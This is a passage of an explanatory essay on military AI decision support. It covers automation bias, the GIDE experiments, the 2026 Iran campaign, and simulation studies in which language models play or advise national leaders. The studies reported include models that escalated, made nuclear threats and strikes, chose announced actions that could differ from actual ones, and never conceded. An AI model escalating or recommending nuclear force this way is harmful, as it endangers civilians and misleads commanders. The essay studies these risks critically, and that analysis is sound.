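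The crews also had the difficult task of picking out rare missile attacks among thousands of aircraft sorties. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory board's count of nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. If a battery had observed every sortie and mistaken one in a thousand for a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms for nine real attacks. Most of its warnings would have been wrong despite its low error rate.

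The Navy relied more on human decisions, and several qualified sailors would work to identify a single radar contact. In 1988 the USS Vincennes nevertheless shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to the CSET study, AEGIS had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

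The comparison shows that either approach can fail, but it can't show which fails more often, because it starts from well-known disasters and doesn't count the engagements that went well. Some of its evidence for the Navy's approach also comes from a 1991 training manual, which can't establish how the Vincennes crew trained three years earlier. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) instead traces accidents with both systems to poor communication between the software's users and the contractors who developed it. In one earlier Patriot failure, the system tracked missiles less precisely after running for a long time, an error that closer attention from the crew would not have corrected. Specialists had already written a fix, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the system for so long without restarting it.

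### How a better tool can let more errors through

The number of wrong recommendations that a headquarters acts on depends on three things:

errors that get through = recommendations × error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses

Suppose one officer reviews recommendations during a ten-hour shift. All the numbers below are invented.

| Case | Recommendations | Error rate | Share missed | Errors that get through |
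|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 100 | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| Better tool, weaker checking | 100 | 5% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Better tool, more recommendations | 600 | 5% | 20% | 6 |
| Better tool, more recommendations and weaker checking | 600 | 5% | 50% | 15 |

The new tool makes half as many mistakes per recommendation, but the officer misses more errors in total in all three cases. That total rises whenever the number of recommendations multiplied by the share of errors missed more than doubles. The last case is the most realistic, because the officer has six minutes to check each recommendation when there are 100 and only one minute when there are 600.

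People may also check software less carefully when it is consistently accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. People who rarely find mistakes probably stop looking for them. Smaller staffs could also weaken checking. Kahn and colleagues report that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match, with about 20 people, the performance of a 2003 targeting cell that needed more than 2,000. Many of the 2,000 were presumably doing work that software does better, but some may also have noticed mistakes.

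A tool that lets through more errors in total can still be better than the one it replaces. In the third case, 1 per cent of recommendations are errors that get through, compared with 2 per cent under the old tool. The new tool would be an improvement if all 600 decisions had to be made anyway. But if the staff considered the extra 500 only because the software could produce them, the additional errors are a drawback of using it. The formula also leaves out omissions, which never reach the officer as recommendations.

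Public accounts of GIDE and the Air Force's MASH trial don't supply the numbers to fill in this formula.

### The September hearing and the Minab strike

On September 16, 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that rely on AI. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that the witnesses were concerned that AI was taking a greater role in identifying and recommending targets while leaving people less time to intervene. Their concern extended beyond autonomous weapons.

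The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which Human Rights Watch published in June, had argued that decision support can degrade human judgment and that review must suit people's cognitive capacities. Human Rights Watch has campaigned on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, so its position was expected. The testimony fits the Patriot record but doesn't show how often reviewers miss errors.

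Oliverio's report links to earlier coverage of a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, during the 2026 war. Calling the strike a case of automation bias would require knowing why it hit a school and whether software had recommended the target. People relying on an out-of-date record could attack a school without using AI, and even if AI had processed the target, something else could have caused the mistake. A wrong recommendation from software would not be enough to show automation bias either, because the reviewers might have had no information that contradicted it.

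Evidence about the wider campaign can't fill this gap. An analyst told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pentagon had used a lot of AI decision support to plan strikes in Iran, but the remark does not concern Minab (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). In a July letter to the defence secretary, Sen. Elizabeth Warren asked whether the department used AI at any stage of target selection and how it validated the results (Warren, 2026). She complained that the department had given Congress no meaningful details about its plans or safeguards.

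Accounts differ on how carefully Israeli officers checked AI recommendations in Gaza. Officers reportedly took about twenty seconds to approve a recommendation from Lavender, a system that helped identify suspected militants. The Israeli military rejected that account, and Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

### What might improve the checking

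People would still make errors without the software. Tired planners misread maps and copy figures incorrectly, and the Vincennes crew made a fatal mistake even though the correct information was available to them. Distrusting the software can also be dangerous, because a commander who rejects a sound warning may lose people it could have saved. The aim is for people to rely on a tool about as much as its accuracy warrants.

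Training has the most encouraging evidence of any remedy, though the study comparing West Point cadets with the public did not assign people to the two groups at random. The cadets also did much better in the practice rounds, getting 77 per cent correct against the public's 52 per cent. Their advantage in resisting bad advice persisted after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Knowledge of AI did not itself predict who followed bad advice, so a short course on how AI works might not reproduce the cadets' results.

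The aircraft experiments also tested a simple confidence label. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whereas the label made almost no difference to the comparable group of civilians. The cadets' response would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the label had no connection to whether the advice was right. The result therefore also shows that an undeserved assurance can sway trained people. A confidence score helps only if someone has checked it against results. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that oversimplified or very demanding explanations can also increase misplaced trust.

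The same body of research gives better support to designs that make people verify an answer for themselves. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), three House members introduced a bill in July to ensure that humans make the final decision when the military uses lethal force. It would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. This would be a stronger check than a second signature, if the source really is separate. In the canal example, a call to the rail yard would help more than another approval based on the same faulty database.

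The Cove suggests several procedures for the officer with ninety seconds. The commander would repeat aloud the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the source of its data. A second person would have to approve the riskier strikes, and the legal officer would ask whether evidence independent of the AI showed that the target was lawful. Afterwards, the unit would keep a record for review. The article calls these procedures "exemplars only" and reports no trial of them. The spoken check might make an officer notice a missing data source, or it might become another rote drill like those that failed Patriot crews.

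Most of these procedures don't address omissions, but a record of the plans the software rejected could help. If planners could see that the software had discarded the sea route because of an old weather report, they could put it back on the list. The record would have to be short enough to read, and it would not include plans the software never generated.

The organisers of a military exercise could test all of these remedies by planting known errors, such as a false railcar count, and recording how many the staff caught with and without each remedy. They could also suppress some genuine alerts to see whether anyone noticed the omissions.

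## Faster decisions and the risk of escalation

VanHerck expected the tools in GIDE to make war less likely. A commander who learns of a threat late has few choices left, some of which involve force, but one who learns of it days earlier can move ships to where the opponent will see them, issue a public warning or give diplomats time to talk. The military calls the time and range of options a leader has before having to act "decision space". On this argument, earlier warning lowers the risk of escalation (a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict) because fewer leaders have to react to a surprise.

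VanHerck gave Breaking Defense a hypothetical example based on March 2021, when Russia massed thousands of troops near Ukraine and the American response was "reactive, not proactive". If satellites, intercepted signals and social media had together given three more days' notice, diplomats and allies could have used that time to negotiate before the troops were in position.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a harder test of this idea. American officials had months of warning and made much of their intelligence public, but Russia attacked anyway. The warning still helped Ukraine and its allies prepare.

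### The claims from GIDE 3

After GIDE 3, VanHerck told reporters that the tools had let the commands get ahead of events by days rather than minutes or hours (Pentagon transcript, *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing*, 2021). Defense One's *AI Gives 'Days of Advanced' Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment*, which covered the same briefing, reported that the experiment had cut the commander's decision cycle from days to minutes "in some instances".

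VanHerck's own examples support a narrower claim, that software sped up the analysis of intelligence. Previously, an analyst might study intelligence for days before anyone else saw it, and analysts never looked at some satellite images. Software could count the cars in a car park or the aircraft on a ramp in seconds. The satellites and radars were the same, so the extra days of warning came mostly from removing the wait for someone to study the data. That saving is believable, but none of the examples concerns how long a commander took to decide.

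The Pentagon published almost no evidence for either claim. Its account of the experiment contains no measurements, so outsiders do not know how many warnings the software gave, how many were false, or how much earlier its warnings came than those of analysts working with the same data. The organisers may have been able to find out, because most of the data was historical and people already knew which movements had mattered.

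### Where the saved time goes

U.S. Northern Command described the technology in GIDE 2 as "enabling faster decision making, thus creating decision space". Whether faster decisions create that space depends on what leaders do with the time they save. A military decision has roughly five parts: sensing a change, analysing it, drafting options, deliberating and carrying out the choice. GIDE's tools mainly shorten the analysis and the drafting, and do not speed up physical movement, such as a ship crossing the Pacific.

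Suppose an opponent will be ready to attack ten days after its first troop movements, and a response has to be in place by then. The figures below, in days, are invented.

| Case | Sensing | Analysis | Drafting | Deliberation | Execution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Leader uses the saved time to deliberate | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
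| Leader acts sooner | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponent speeds up by four days too | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The software saves four days. A leader who uses them to deliberate has five days instead of one to check the warning, consult allies and find out whether the opponent will talk. A leader who acts sooner has the response in place on day six, but has still deliberated for only one day. If the opponent has bought similar software and will now be ready on day six, the leader must act after one day of deliberation. If the opponent saves five days, the leader has no time to deliberate. Both sides can therefore lose the time they gained, and neither can safely slow down unless the other does too.

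Fear that the opponent will move first pushes leaders to act sooner. Aircraft on the ground and ships in port are easy targets, so waiting can mean losing them. Leaders can feel this pressure even when neither side wants a war, because they only have to believe that the other side might be about to strike. That is easier to believe when the opponent is faster.

Military thinkers also tend to treat speed as an advantage in itself. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) argues that AI lets a force limit an adversary's responses by "accelerating commitment", which also leaves less opportunity for political intervention. Annett, a researcher at the National Defense University, recommends designing command systems for "exercising human authority at machine speed", but also calls for measures of decision quality and of how well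 leaders can control escalation. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) add that competition can make institutions less willing to evaluate and debate what they adopt.

For example, a 2026 CSET study proposes that decision support could let the military reconsider the 72-hour cycle it has used for decades to plan each day's air operations. A shorter cycle would let planners use more recent information, which could prevent mistakes. But if the cycle fell to 24 hours, the military would use the saved time to speed up the campaign rather than to consider each plan for longer.

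Other pressures favour deliberation. Allies need time to agree, and a president can refuse to decide before the last safe moment. A leader whose forces could survive a first attack has less reason to hurry, whatever software the opponent has. GIDE's shared workspace could also allow more time for deliberation, since the commands begin discussing a problem earlier. But the extra time is less useful if leaders have to spend it absorbing more information. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and speed up escalation.

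### Routes to escalation

At the GIDE 3 briefing, a reporter asked VanHerck whether the tools might create a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people who already suspect an adversary read the data as confirming their suspicions. VanHerck thought the opposite was true, because leaders who get information late have to react, possibly by escalating, whereas those who get it early can "pick up the phone". His reasoning is good if the early warning is accurate.

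If the warning is false, a leader may prepare for an attack that nobody planned. In November 1979 a training scenario got into the live computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command that VanHerck later led, and looked like a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked with the satellite and radar operators, who saw no attack. Software could speed up such checks, and Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how early-warning systems process and verify information. AI could also produce more false warnings to check. VanHerck said that about 98 per cent of the data from one radar network had gone unanalysed before Pathfinder, which assessed all of it. Analysing about fifty times as much data could produce about fifty times as many false alarms unless the error rate fell.

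Even a correct warning can cause trouble if the opponent mistakes the response for an attack. Early evidence is usually ambiguous, and the opponent may not yet have decided what to do. VanHerck wanted to use the extra days partly to position forces, and he described how Space Command was developing options to threaten a competitor's space capabilities. American officers might regard this as deterrence, but the opponent would see a threat to its satellites and might decide to use them, or fight for them, before losing them.

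The list of options can also lean towards force. GIDE's readiness data covers aircraft and ships, but not concessions that the other government might accept. Unless diplomats add their own proposals, a commander could receive five feasible military plans and no diplomatic one.

Finally, the opponent may have similar software. American tools might flag activity at one of its bomber bases, and American commanders might disperse their own aircraft as a precaution. The opponent's tools would then flag the dispersal and recommend a higher alert, which the American tools would flag in turn. People could approve every step and still reach a crisis before the two leaders had spoken. This example is hypothetical. Governments may also have a reason to remove people from the process. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective,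 because an opponent may find a threat more credible if nobody can call it off.

### Simulated crises

Researchers have studied some of these dangers by giving language models control of imaginary countries. One such study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), cites a 2023 Bloomberg report that the Pentagon was testing five language models on planning in a simulated conflict. Strohmeyer, who planned the first GIDE rounds, was on the testing team and thought the military could deploy the technology "in the very near term".

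Rivera and colleagues also tested five models, all now old. In each simulation, one model ran eight countries for 14 simulated days and picked from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack. They scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of its actions in that scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, chose nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time.

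The instructions given to a model can change these results considerably. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral scenario with a small model, Mistral 7B. Asking it to write out strategies for de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent. Making its output less random cut the score by up to 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But if fewer than 50 added words can more than halve the score, a carelessly written prompt might raise it just as easily. The experiment also did not measure whether the countries that escalated less achieved their aims, so its score would not distinguish successful restraint from immediate surrender.

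An instruction to avoid escalation can also fail. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave simulated advisers three presidential priorities in a fictional US-China crisis, in this order: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often with these priorities than without them.

The same study compared models with people by having 214 national security experts play the game in 48 teams and using three OpenAI models to simulate other teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine. All three models were more inclined than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting. The simulated teams behaved much the same whether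 the researchers described their members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, and their discussions contained little real disagreement. A headquarters that replaced part of its staff debate with such a simulation would save time but lose much of the disagreement that makes the debate useful.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models over longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could differ from the one announced. Every game included nuclear signalling, such as raised alerts. Claude reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. These figures appear to include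 threats of strategic nuclear attack, which rank higher on Payne's scale than actual tactical use, so they probably overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options to concede or surrender.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its median peak score was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. This resembles the problem in the table above, where a faster opponent brings the deadline forward. However, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not isolate the effect of the deadlines.

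The games also included occasional accidents, in which the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and only that player knew it was unintended. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident raised a choice that was already extreme. Opponents could not tell accidents from deliberate attacks, and they de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, accidental or not. There were few games, though, and the setup encouraged conflict, since each game had a winner and the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable.

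### Playing a leader and advising one

In Payne's games, the model's choice became the country's action. A tool like Matchmaker gives its options to a staff, who can reject them, ask for others or wait. People would remove some of the worst ideas, so the simulations may exaggerate the danger of decision support. But they leave out dangers particular to advice, such as automation bias and a list of options that includes no diplomatic one. Rivera and colleagues warned that people who follow a model's advice with little thought effectively leave the model in charge.

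*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing models as advisers. The researchers, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, varying which country received the advice. They posed each version five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. A ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, like the one in the Senate's draft defence bill, would not stop a model from giving this advice.

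The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. A staff that asked once would see a single confident recommendation, with no sign that asking again might produce a different one. Asking several times would expose the problem and take up only a little of the time saved.

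The models' recommendations also varied with the country they were advising. They recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some differences between countries may reflect real strategy. These differences could still affect an American headquarters that uses a model to predict its adversary, as the algorithm in GIDE 1 did. If the model exaggerates North Korea's readiness to make nuclear threats, American planners may prepare for a threat that North Korea does not intend to make. Jensen and colleagues asked the models for recommendations rather than predictions, so their study did not test this possibility.

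The study has no human answers for comparison, and its five options did not include private talks or requests for more information, so it cannot show whether a model's advice is more aggressive than an expert's. None of these simulations measured how a model's advice changes a commander's decision. An experiment could measure this by giving similar staffs the same crisis, some with a model's advice and some without, and recording their choices and how long they deliberated.

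### The Iran campaign

The 2026 campaign against Iran is the largest public example of related software in actual use. In May, Stanley testified that the Maven Smart System and the Pentagon's War Data Platform had "in just weeks" helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In a March statement that CSET quotes, Adm. Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that AI could reduce some processes from hours or days to seconds, but that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

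It is unclear which part of a decision takes seconds. Stanley also testified that synchronising targeting in the region had gone from weeks to hours, so the "seconds" most likely describe only analysis, or the movement of data between systems, as VanHerck's examples did in 2021. They cannot cover the whole process or include an aircraft's flight to its target. If the time saved was in analysis or data movement, people may have had longer to consider each target, or commanders may have used that time to strike more of them.

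The number of targets does not settle this either. Forty officers working eight hours a day could spend an hour on each of 13,000 targets and finish in about six weeks. At twenty seconds per target, a single officer would need about 72 hours. Stanley does not say how long people reviewed each target, how many reviewers there were or how many recommendations they rejected. The testimony also includes no count of targets struck in error, so it cannot help explain the strike on the school in Minab. For Stanley, the campaign had shown that the software works, and the remaining question was how to extend it to over three million users. The figures support the claim that it works quickly and at scale, but they do not measure the quality of the judgments.

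The testimony is even less informative about escalation. Stanley mentions that early in the campaign Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. This widened the conflict, but Iran might have done the same if the American campaign had been slower. VanHerck's argument concerned the days before a war, when an early warning might still prevent one, but Stanley's figures all come from a war that had already begun.
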